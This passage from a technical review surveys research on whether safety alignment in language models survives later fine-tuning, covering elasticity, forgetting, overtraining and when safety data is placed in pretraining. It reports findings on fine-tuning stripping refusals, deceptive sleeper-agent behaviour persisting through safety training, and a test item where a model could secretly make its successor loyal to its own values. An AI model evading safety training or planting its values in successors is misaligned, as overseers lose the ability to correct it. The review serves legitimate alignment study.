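Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable for the image networks, but sometimes made it less stable for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT that had been pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps. On two of the five language tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers between disturbed and undisturbed copies. OLMo, fine-tuned on mathematics problems, could also become less stable with longer pretraining. The researchers suspect that the models had become too closely fitted to their pretraining text, which may be related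 to the finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

"Less stable" here means that a small disturbance can change where fine-tuning ends, not that the model loses more of what it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning could reach the same basin every time and still remove all the model's refusals, or it could reach a different basin each time and preserve them.

The 100 copies of BERT show the same limit on what an earlier stage can determine. They all started from one finished pretraining run, yet fine-tuning split them into different basins. Pretraining hadn't determined whether the model would use the shortcut, whatever else it had fixed.

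### Why commitment doesn't protect against a new objective

Lin and Wang's tasks each have a correct rule, and the network learns it in one sharp step that is easy to date. But a disposition such as honesty can appear gradually and to different degrees in different situations. Large language models also usually see most of their text only a few times, so they may not go through a long period when they have fitted the training data but learned nothing general. Lin and Wang say it is unclear whether the pattern extends beyond small algorithmic tasks.

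The method is easier to transfer to language models than the result. Researchers could copy a model at several points in pretraining, give each copy the same short disturbance, finish training as usual, and then measure its dispositions. This would show when chance or unusual data can still redirect the model's dispositions, but not how well they resist fine-tuning. To measure that resistance, researchers would have to fine-tune all the copies against the same disposition, under the four conditions for a fair comparison that the fly experiments suggest.

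This is because the objective stayed the same in both experiments. After a pulse or a dose of noise, the network resumed its original training, which could correct the disturbance. Fine-tuning replaces the old objective with a new one, so there may be nothing to return the model to its earlier state.

A model with one weight shows the difference between disturbing a weight and changing the loss. Suppose the old loss is ½k(w − a)², which is lowest at w = a and rises more steeply when k is larger. If something nudges the weight away from a, each training step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηk, where η is the learning rate. The weight therefore recovers quickly when k is large and the valley is steep and narrow. If ½m(w − b)² then replaces the old loss, each step multiplies the distance from b by 1 − ηm, so k no longer affects how the weight moves. If training uses both losses together,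 the weight settles at (ka + mb)/(k + m), which is closer to a when k is larger.

With η = 0.1 and m = 1, a narrow valley and a wide one compare as follows:

| | Narrow valley (k = 5) | Wide valley (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a nudge left after 10 steps of the old training | 0.1% | 60% |
| Part of the old behaviour left after 10 steps of the new training alone | 35% | 35% |
| Part of the old behaviour left after long training on both | 83% | 33% |

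The narrow valley recovers from a nudge far better, but it gives no protection when the new training completely replaces the old. Real networks have billions of weights, and the same internal features may affect both losses, so steepness under the old loss could still predict retention. Experiments would have to show this, because it doesn't follow from the networks having been hard to redirect during the original run. The calculation suggests that canalization should protect a behaviour best when developers mix some of the original training data into fine-tuning, because the old objective then continues to correct the weights.

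## Return to pretrained behaviour after fine-tuning

In the one-weight example, the steepness of the old valley stopped mattering once new training replaced the old loss, because nothing was left to bring the weight back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models nevertheless tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency it calls *elasticity*. The paper uses elasticity to explain why a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo much of a model's alignment, which is training to behave as its developers intend, for example by giving safe answers. If this is right, something like canalization protects pretrained behaviour and works against whatever developers add later.

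Elasticity has two parts. *Resistance* means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original pattern of outputs, so training it away from that pattern is harder than training it back. *Rebound* means that the more thoroughly developers have aligned a model, the faster it returns to that pattern when someone fine-tunes it in the opposite direction.

### The compression argument

Predicting text is almost the same task as compressing it, because an efficient code uses fewer bits for more probable tokens. The code's average length is the training loss in different units. Ji and colleagues treat a model as a program that compresses all its training data together, then ask how well the model compresses each part when a little new data is added.

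Let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the much smaller alignment data. According to their theorem, adding a small third dataset changes the compression of each by an amount inversely related to its size. Apart from a constant factor,

|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the change in bits per token. Suppose there are 10¹² pretraining tokens and 10⁸ alignment tokens. The pretraining data are 10,000 times larger, so the compression of the alignment data should change about 10,000 times as much. If pretraining text changes by a millionth of a bit per token, alignment text changes by a hundredth of a bit. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further, and a small dataset corresponds to a weak spring.

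The theorem assumes that the model learns from all the data at once, in proportion to its volume, but developers train models in stages. This makes a large difference. Suppose that the pretraining text answers a certain question "yes" 90% of the time and the alignment data answer it "yes" 10% of the time. A model that compressed both together would give "yes" a probability of

(10¹² × 0.9 + 10⁸ × 0.1) / (10¹² + 10⁸) ≈ 0.89992

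so the alignment data would have had almost no effect. A real model that trained on the alignment data last could end up close to 10%. The theorem therefore describes the disturbance of a model that was hardly aligned to begin with.

Another problem is that the theorem has both datasets' compression changing in the same direction. The joint model's probabilities are already the best possible code for the two datasets combined, so a tiny change in them leaves the combined length almost the same. If one dataset becomes harder to compress, the other must become easier. For example, adding a third dataset of 10⁶ tokens that answers "yes" half the time lowers the probability of "yes" by about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which makes the pretraining text slightly harder to compress and the alignment data slightly easier. The two changes differ by a factor of 10,000, so the inverse relation to size holds in this calculation,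 but it gives no reason to expect alignment to erode because the alignment data become easier to compress.

Elasticity could still be real, because an argument can fail and its conclusion be true. The case for it rests on the experiments.

### Training forwards and backwards

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (truthful answers) and BeaverTails (safe conversation). They divided each dataset into three equal parts, saved a copy of the model after training on each part, and collected every copy's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later copies' answers (forward training) and later copies to imitate earlier copies' answers (backward training).

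For the first two copies of Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the training loss was 0.1589 for backward training and 0.2018 for forward training. Backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gap varied, from 0.0961 in one to 0.0002 in another. The paper gives no error bars for these losses.

The two directions used different target text, which could explain the result. The lowest loss a model can reach depends on how predictable the text is. If the earlier copies gave shorter or more repetitive answers, those answers would be easier for any model to learn. Researchers could check this by training a separate model on both sets of answers.

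The later copy had also passed through the earlier copy's state, while the earlier copy had never been trained on the data that produced the later one. Relearning may be easier than learning something new, even if the model has no tendency to revert. The losses are consistent with resistance but are weak evidence for it.

### Faster reversal after more training

The rebound experiments used Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B. In one task, the models learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and in the other they learned to give safe answers. Ji and colleagues trained copies of the models on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 such examples, then fine-tuned these copies on between 100 and 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers.

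Copies of the model that had trained on more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores declined faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep decline to rebound and the levelling off to resistance, as the model approaches its pretrained behaviour.

The one-weight model explains the faster fall, because each step of new training removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to the new target. If one weight starts 10 units from the target and another starts 6 away, halving both distances leaves them 5 and 3 away. The first weight has moved faster but is still further from the target. The model can't explain why the copies with more positive training ended up worse than the others.

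The pattern also appeared when Ji and colleagues put negative examples first in the review task, so it isn't limited to positive or safe behaviour. It appeared with DPO too. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining showed the same trend, with the longest-trained copy declining fastest at first.

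The levelling off could occur simply because learning usually slows as a model gets closer to fitting its new examples. Negative examples also push a positively trained model in the same direction as a return to pretraining would, at least until it reaches its pretrained level, so a stronger test would use data that favour neither positive nor negative answers.

### Reversal in both directions and on neutral data

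Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closer to such a test. They split the effect of each fine-tuning step into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current outputs. In the simplest case, with a single choice between possible answers, the rebound force is

F = −q Σ aᵢ² + (1 − q) Σ bⱼ²

Here q is the probability of an aligned answer, aᵢ is the share of that probability that goes to the i-th aligned answer, and bⱼ is the share of the remaining probability that goes to the j-th unaligned answer. Suppose q is 0.9 and there are ten equally likely unaligned answers. If the model always refuses with the same sentence, F = −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it chooses equally among ten refusals, F = −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. A model that has learned a narrow set of aligned answers should therefore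 be easier to reverse.

The rebound force is one of the two terms in the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. Despite its name, its formula does not include the pretrained model. The other term, the driving force, cancels it exactly if the new data match the model's own outputs. The rebound force affects how easily fine-tuning changes the model, but the new data help determine the direction of the change. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly applies elasticity to individual training examples. It argues that examples are most likely to cause reversion when their target answers differ most from the aligned model's predictions.

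In experiments by Huang and colleagues, models that had learned to give safe answers quickly returned to their starting level when trained on unsafe ones. Models that had learned misaligned behaviour also returned quickly when trained on benign answers. The researchers then fine-tuned safety-trained models on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions not aimed at safety. Safety still declined, and at the same level of safety it declined faster in models trained on fixed templates than in those trained on varied answers.

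This is better evidence of a return than training on unsafe answers provides. But Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned every model on Alpaca before its safety training, to teach it to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on Alpaca again partly restored an earlier objective, so the experiment doesn't show that a model returns to earlier behaviour without training on familiar data.

The return was also incomplete. Huang and colleagues selected copies whose behaviour had gone back to its starting level and retrained them on the original examples. Copies that had first trained for longer relearned faster. In one run, Gemma-2-2B initially gave the tokens of the safe answers an average log-probability of −1.376, which corresponds to a typical probability of 25% per token. After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal of its behaviour, the average was still −1.041, or 35% per token. The remaining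 difference was a kind of cryptic variation, since it affected the models' behaviour only when they trained again.

### What remains inside the model

The earlier paper *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it. The researchers trained small transformers to count certain letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count a different letter. In some of these models, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring back the old ability. The researchers called the small, localised change made by fine-tuning a *wrapper*, because the original ability remained underneath.

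Jain and colleagues also took models that wrote children's stories and fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of a model's stories had a twist. They then trained that model to write twists again and compared it with a control model whose pretraining stories had contained no twists.

| Steps of training on twists | Twists in pretraining, then suppressed | No twists in pretraining |
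|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The first model recovered the ability much faster, although the two models looked the same at the start. Nearly all the percentages in these tests are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only a few stories. The result shows that the ability remained available, but the model recovered it by training on twists, and nothing suggests that it would have returned without that training.

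Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long such hidden abilities last. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol had several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. In the main experiment, each symbol had six expansions, and the fine-tuning data used only three of them. The models soon stopped producing the other three, but when one appeared in a prompt, they still treated it as equivalent to the expansions they used. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it began to break down.

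Luo and colleagues distinguish fast *suppression* of behaviour from slow *drift* in the internal representations that support it. They attribute suppression to a steady push from the fine-tuning data and drift to random differences between batches. With the optimizer they used, a steady push moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt after t steps, where η is the learning rate. Random pushes partly cancel out, so the distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η for suppression and 1/η² for drift. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make suppression 10 times slower and drift 100 times slower.

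Experiments at three learning rates fit these two rules. The researchers also changed the loss so that it no longer pushed down forms the model had already suppressed. The internal drift continued as before, which supports their view that random noise causes it.

A small transformer trained on English and French behaved similarly. When training continued only on English, the model largely stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after about that point. If French text returned before the deterioration began, the model recovered immediately. Afterwards, it relearned French much less readily. In two larger models for writing computer code, the same delay between the change in output and the change in representation appeared only in some cases. The main experiments covered only fine-tuning on a narrower part of the pretraining data,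 so the timing may be different when fine-tuning teaches something new.

As drift carries the weights further from their pretrained values, the suppressed ability becomes harder to recover. A spring would instead pull the weights back. In the artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues could slow or prevent the loss by adding such a pull themselves, as a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights.

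A behaviour can return without the weights returning to their earlier values. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, changed models' behaviour by editing their weights directly and then gave them ordinary further training. In some cases the original behaviour largely recovered while the edit stayed almost entirely in place. The amount of recovery depended on how strongly the new training favoured the original behaviour, which is easier to explain by the effect of the new data than by a constant tendency to revert.

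### When longer pretraining makes a model more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can make what a model has learned more vulnerable to fine-tuning, the reverse of what we would expect if the volume of pretraining data protected it. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on a dataset of assistant conversations, it performed more than 2% worse than that copy on several standard tests, and about as well as a copy that had seen only 1.5 trillion.

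Springer and colleagues attribute this to *progressive sensitivity*, meaning that the same disturbance does more damage to a model that has trained for longer. They showed this in models with 15 to 90 million weights, pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. When they added the same amount of noise to the weights, or fine-tuned at the same learning rate, the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict general web text.

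They also worked out the effect of noise in a simplified two-layer network that learns one feature of its data at a time. Learning feature n changes the loss after the noise by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

where d is the number of inputs, γ is the size of the noise and σₙ is the strength of the feature. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, 2dγ² is 2. A feature of strength 3 can lower the loss by up to 3, but a feature of strength 1 raises it by at least 1. Each new feature helps prediction but also gives the noise something else to damage. Since the network learns strong features first, longer training eventually does more harm than good if noise follows.

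This result contradicts the compression argument's prediction that a model's compression of its pretraining text should change less as the volume of that text grows. It also suggests that TinyLlama models with more pretraining may have lost their positive tone faster because any given change to their weights had a larger effect, without any pull towards their earlier behaviour. This sensitivity is less likely to explain why larger models rebounded more, because Springer and colleagues did not see the harm from longer pretraining in 7-billion-weight models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

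The amount of text may not be the only cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so later copies of a model differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. Springer and colleagues point out this confound in their OLMo experiments, and it may affect the TinyLlama comparison too. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) estimated *sharpness* by measuring how much a model's predictions change when a little noise is added to its weights. In two models pretrained at a constant learning rate for most of the run, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

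Rofin and colleagues say they can't claim causation. The learning rate also can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and still found more damage in models trained on more tokens. Developers can reduce the damage by fine-tuning with a low learning rate. Rofin and colleagues found that this preserved more of a model's general abilities, even among models that reached the same fine-tuning loss.

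The one-weight model shows how a behaviour can be both canalized and fragile. Moving the weight a distance δ from the bottom of the old valley raises the old loss by ½kδ². If δ is 1, the increase is 2.5 in the narrow valley (k = 5) and 0.25 in the wide one (k = 0.5). While the old training continues, it returns a nudged weight to the bottom faster in the narrow valley, but the old behaviour also gets worse by more there when new training moves the weight and holds it away from the bottom. This may help explain why longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable in some of the language models that Kwok and colleagues disturbed.

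### Return, forgetting and lack of exercise

At least three different processes could be involved when a model loses alignment or a behaviour lasts. Losing alignment therefore doesn't necessarily mean returning to pretrained behaviour, and a behaviour can last without being resistant to change.

| Process | Effect of later training | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Active return | Moves the behaviour towards its pretrained level, from above or below | The change stops at that level, even with unrelated data |
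| Forgetting | Damages what supports the behaviour | Related abilities also get worse, and the change has no fixed end point |
| Lack of exercise | Leaves the behaviour alone | The behaviour survives unrelated training but disappears once the examples call it up and correct it |

A behaviour can look very robust because training rarely triggers it. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that deceptive behaviour can persist through safety training, which could happen if the safety examples seldom trigger it. Persistence for this reason doesn't show that the behaviour is canalized against training aimed at it, because no such training has taken place.

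The evidence for forgetting is strong. Springer and colleagues saw general abilities decline, and Luo and colleagues saw internal representations decay without being pushed in a particular direction. There is less evidence that models actively return to pretrained behaviour. The reversals that Ji and colleagues found mostly followed training that itself pushed towards the reversal, and Alpaca was already familiar to the models that Huang and colleagues tested. Whether the cause is forgetting or active return, the timing and amount of safety data could also affect how much of a behaviour lasts.

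A cleaner test would start with a pretrained model that refuses, say, 40% of a set of harmful requests. Researchers could train one copy to refuse 80% and another to refuse 10%, then fine-tune both on unfamiliar text unrelated to refusal. Active return predicts that both copies will move towards 40%. Lack of exercise predicts that they will stay near 80% and 10%. Forgetting could take them to almost any level, perhaps with a loss of other abilities. The researchers should also fine-tune the original pretrained model on the same text. If its refusal rate fell to 20% and both copies also reached 20%, the new data would be determining the rate, so the copies' agreement would not be evidence of a return to pretrained behaviour.

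## Safety data placed at different points in training: what survives later training

Waddington's founding flies and the line he bred against the crossveinless trait looked alike until he heated them. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made a similar comparison with language models. They trained six copies of one model on different text for a short final stretch of pretraining, then fine-tuned all six identically. The copies refused harmful requests about equally often, but after further identical training, some lost many more of their refusals than others.

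### Six copies that refuse alike

The six copies came from a version of OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion weights, that was saved after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each copy then trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total. One copy trained on ordinary web text. The other five each trained on one of these: web text chosen by a different filter, mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI models ought to behave, or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

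The researchers then trained all six copies on the same 100,000 example answers, some of which were refusals. Afterwards the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%, averaged over three sets of test requests. Next, the researchers used the preference-training algorithm DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers. This stage rewarded general helpfulness and did not target safety.

Lu and colleagues call the fall in refusals during this stage *erosion*. A copy's *protection* is how much less it lost than the web copy:

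E = R(before) − R(after)

P = E(web copy) − E(copy)

Here R is the percentage of harmful requests that the copy refuses.

| Test requests | Erosion, web copy | Erosion, safety copy | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The average protection was 32.2 − 24.0 = 8.2 percentage points. The safety copy started 1.3 points below the web copy and finished about 7 points above it. The difference between the two copies was something like cryptic variation. It had been there all along but showed only when further training disturbed them.

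A seventh copy, which skipped the final stretch, lost 37.8 points, so even ordinary web text helped a little. The mathematical pages and the differently filtered web text gave no more protection than ordinary web text. Text about how AI should behave had no consistent effect, although it contained more stock refusal phrases than the safety text. So the safety copy had probably learned more than a few phrases to repeat.

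Lu and colleagues conclude that protection depends on the content of the final stretch. The synthetic educational text is a problem for this conclusion because it had nothing to do with safety, yet the copy trained on it ended with an average refusal rate that did not differ significantly from the safety copy's.

### How fair the comparison is

The experiment meets most of the four conditions that the fly experiments suggested for a comparison like this. Both copies received the same disturbance, which changed their weights by almost exactly the same amount. On ordinary answers, the safety copy's probabilities shifted about 7% less than the web copy's. That difference is too small to explain why the safety copy's refusal fell by a quarter less than the web copy's.

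A second experiment gives cleaner evidence. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The web copy reached 59.4% accuracy and the safety copy 58.7%, so both learned the task about equally well. During this training, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy. On another arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points respectively. Arithmetic rewards neither favour nor penalise refusal, so these losses were side effects, the kind of change that canalization seemed most likely to predict.

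The researchers also tried a weaker disturbance, a shorter run of DPO on about 20,000 comparisons by human voters. The web copy lost 9.1 points and the safety copy lost 6.8, again about a quarter less.

The match before the disturbance is less certain because Lu and colleagues counted refusals, and two models with similar counts can differ in their log-odds of refusing, as in the earlier example of 99.9% and 99.999%. They identified refusals by looking for ten stock phrases near the start of each answer. This method agreed with a trained classifier on 97–99% of answers, so the counts are reliable.

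The safety copy's refusals may therefore have started out firmer, rather than being less sensitive to training. Only lower sensitivity would be canalization in the sense of a smaller k in the earlier formula m − kd. Measuring the probability of refusal before DPO would help distinguish the two.

Chance is a less likely explanation, although the three random seeds covered only fine-tuning and everything after it, not the final stretch of pretraining. Another safety copy, which went through the safety text once instead of about 2.3 times, also kept most of the protection. The researchers repeated the comparison with Pythia-1B, a model from another family, and found erosion of 25.3 points for the web copy and 10.5 for the safety copy.

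### The effect of order and dose

Lu and colleagues tested whether the safety text had to come last by training two more copies on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million of filtered web text, in opposite orders.

| Test requests | Erosion, safety text last | Erosion, safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 34.8 | 50.7 |
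| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 |

Both copies had seen the same text, so the 15-point difference must come from the order or from chance. The copy that saw the safety text first did no better than copies that had seen none. Another 500 million tokens of web text had removed the protection.

The protection also faded when the same 500 million tokens followed a longer period of pretraining. It was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion, when the safety text amounted to only 0.0125% of what had come before. (The first figure differs from 8.2 because these tests included some requests that also appeared in the safety text.)

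Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the shrinking share of safety text, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. At 504 billion tokens, the protection varied so much between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, that it could have been zero. The later models also differed in more than the share of safety text. After 4 trillion tokens, both copies still refused over 99% of the AdvBench requests after DPO, which left almost no erosion to compare. In a second test, the researchers kept the 49-billion-token starting point and used less safety text. Training on 50 million tokens of it still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none. This confirms that the amount of safety text matters, but the test reduced the absolute amount and the share together, so it can't separate their effects.

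The safety copy also kept more of its refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. On a set of these, the web copy's refusals fell by 13.5 points more than the safety copy's, a larger gap than on any set of harmful requests in the same rerun. The harmfulness of the two copies' answers, as scored by a classifier, differed weakly at most. The safety text had therefore preserved a general tendency to refuse without making the model better at telling which requests were dangerous. It also lowered the average score on four tests of general ability by 0.9 points. In Pythia, though, the two copies refused harmless requests equally often, so these extra refusals may be avoidable.

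### Mixing the later data into pretraining

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found another difference that tests before further training would not reveal. They trained their models in three stages. In the main example, a model with 135 million weights trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on a smaller collection about music, and finally on text about chemistry. The researchers then used the model's loss on new music text to measure how much it had retained from the music collection.

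They varied how much of the music collection they also mixed into the first stage, from none of it to one full pass. In the second stage, every model trained on music until its loss stopped improving. At that point, the amount of music in the first stage had made hardly any difference. After the chemistry stage, however, models that had seen more music during pretraining had kept more of it. This held for collections of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

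Those models had also been trained on more music in total, so the researchers ran another version in which they trained every model on the collection exactly once. Moving some of the music from the second stage into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after the second stage but better at retaining it. Feng and colleagues report that the best division put some of the music in each stage. Mixing second-stage data into pretraining also improved retention when the second stage taught instruction-following instead of music, and in models with a billion weights.

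They explain the result with a simplified two-layer network. The strength of each feature in it is a product s = uv, with one number from each layer. If the data call for a strength of β, gradient descent on ½(s − β)² changes the two numbers by

Δu = −ηv(s − β) and Δv = −ηu(s − β)

If u and v are both zero, training changes neither. So a feature that is missing when the music stage begins stays missing, and the network can fit the music only by changing features it also uses for other text. Chemistry training then changes those shared features again, which damages what the network learned about music.

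When music is mixed into the pretraining data, the network learns separate features for it if their effective strength is above some threshold. This strength is αβ, where α is the fraction of the data that is music. With β = 5 and a threshold of 0.1, 3% music is enough, since it gives a strength of 0.15. Chemistry text doesn't activate these features, so chemistry training doesn't change them.

The theory treats unused features as exactly zero after pretraining. In a real network they would be small but not zero, so the network could still learn them during the music stage, but more slowly. The protection the theory describes is what the previous section called lack of exercise, and it would last only until later training used the same features.

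Separate circuits can also come from teaching one task before another. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. They trained some networks on both tasks equally often throughout. For others, one task made up 90% of the data at first, and its share fell gradually to 50%.

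When the researchers later trained the networks to refuse one task, the evenly trained ones also refused much of the other task for a while, but the unevenly trained ones rarely did. This was because the evenly trained networks used attention in the second layer for both tasks. Disabling it damaged both tasks in those networks, but in the unevenly trained ones it destroyed copying of the first symbol and left copying of the last symbol 99.1% accurate. The tasks were tiny, but the result suggests that what fine-tuning damages depends on which behaviours share parts of the network.

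### Safety data early, late or throughout

Feng and colleagues cite *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that safety measures work better the earlier they begin, but its results are more mixed. Sam, Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They added harmful web text that they had rewritten to explain the dangers, along with examples of refusals. In one version they also tagged harmful passages with a special marker. These additions began at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models were trained only on text judged safe.

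With ordinary sampling, the models were safest when the additions began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the model with a start at 20% was safest. When a search procedure discarded answers likely to lead to the harmful-content marker, starting immediately was usually best, possibly because a model that sees the marker throughout pretraining learns better what it stands for. Earlier starts also meant more safety data, with up to 600 billion tokens of modified training compared with 240 billion for a start at 60%. But Sam and colleagues point out that more data did not consistently make the models safer, so the amount alone can't explain the results.

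Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of training on documents about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them *misaligned*, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to its own values. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of documents in which AIs behave well in such situations, the rate fell to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

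To study timing, Tice and colleagues added the documents throughout, only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which included other kinds of safety examples.

| When the documents appeared | Misaligned choices before fine-tuning | Misaligned choices after fine-tuning and DPO | Share of the advantage that remained |
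|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% | – |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 61% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 28% |
| Last billion tokens only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 45% |

The last column shows the share of each model's lead over the model without documents that remained after the later stages. For the model given documents throughout, this is (34.9 − 13.2) / (44.7 − 9.2), or 61%. If the prompt adds "You are an AI assistant", the shares are higher, at 81%, 54% and 61%, but their order is the same.

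Documents added latest in training had the largest effect at first, while documents added throughout training had the most lasting effect. But the model trained with documents throughout received about 5.5 billion tokens of them, 11 times as many as the other two models received. Of the two late placements, which used the same number of documents, the later one did better both before and after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

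Tice and colleagues' results for documents about badly behaved AIs show that early lessons do not always last. Spreading these documents throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices to 50.8%, but after the later stages the rate was 26.9%, lower than for the model that was never trained on them. When the documents came only at the end, the rate was 73.5% before the later stages and 45.7% after them. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to correct.

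### Whether "earlier lasts longer" conflicts with "last place protects"

Feng and colleagues' results suggest that developers should introduce important data early, while Lu and colleagues' results suggest saving it for the end. The two findings do not conflict in most of the experiments, because the models given the data early were still being trained on it at the end.

| Study | Placements compared | Was the data also present at the end? | Measure | Model size (weights) | Share of pretraining |
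|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Safety text last, or followed by web text | Only in one copy | Refusals lost | 1 billion | About 1% |
| Feng and colleagues | Music mixed into pretraining, or saved for a separate stage | Yes, in the main experiment | Loss on music text | 135 million | 0.3–3% |
| Sam and colleagues | Safety additions from 0%, 20% or 60% onwards | Yes | Harmful answers | 1.7 billion | Larger with earlier starts |
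| Tice and colleagues | Documents throughout, in midtraining, or at the end | Yes | Choices between two actions | 6.9 billion | About 1% throughout, 0.09% if late |

Feng and colleagues compared safety data placed both early and late with safety data placed only late. Sam and colleagues varied when the safety data started, but always continued it until pretraining ended. Only Lu and colleagues tested a model trained on safety text and then on a long run of other text before fine-tuning, and it lost the protection. The evidence therefore supports starting safety data early and continuing it to the end, but gives little support for starting early and then stopping.

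The findings still conflict somewhat. Under Feng and colleagues' theory, features found only in safety text should survive later training on web text that doesn't use them, so the copy that saw safety text first should have kept its protection. Perhaps safety text and web text share too many features for the theory to apply.

Whether the safety text is mixed with other text may also matter. Lu and colleagues gave the safety text in one block, so later training on web text could freely overwrite its effects. When developers mix two kinds of text, training favours weights that suit both, just as training on two losses together in the one-weight example settled between their two targets. This may be why a mixture of a few percent had lasting effects two stages later.

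The measures also differ. Tice and colleagues' documents showed AIs making the kinds of choice the test covered, and 500 million tokens of them had a large effect even after 550 billion tokens of other training. Lu and colleagues' safety text changed only how much the next stage reduced the refusal rate, without raising the rate itself, and this effect was hard to detect when the text made up a similar share of training. Teaching a behaviour directly may take a smaller share of the data than making a behaviour learned in another stage persist.

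Researchers could separate the effect of timing from that of amount by training three models on the same number of safety documents. The first model would see them only in the first half of pretraining, the second evenly throughout, and the third only at the end. After later training, the first model should retain more of what it learned from them than the third if early learning is durable in itself, and less if recency matters more. If the second model retained the most, that would suggest that mixing safety documents with other data throughout pretraining helps.

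### Midtraining and wash-out

Developers can also train a model on additional documents after pretraining, in a stage called midtraining. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on synthetic documents related to a written specification. They then fine-tuned it on answers by Claude, Anthropic's model, that followed the specification. In one version, the specification set out a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the model less inclined to act in its own interest. They compared this model with one that had only the fine-tuning.

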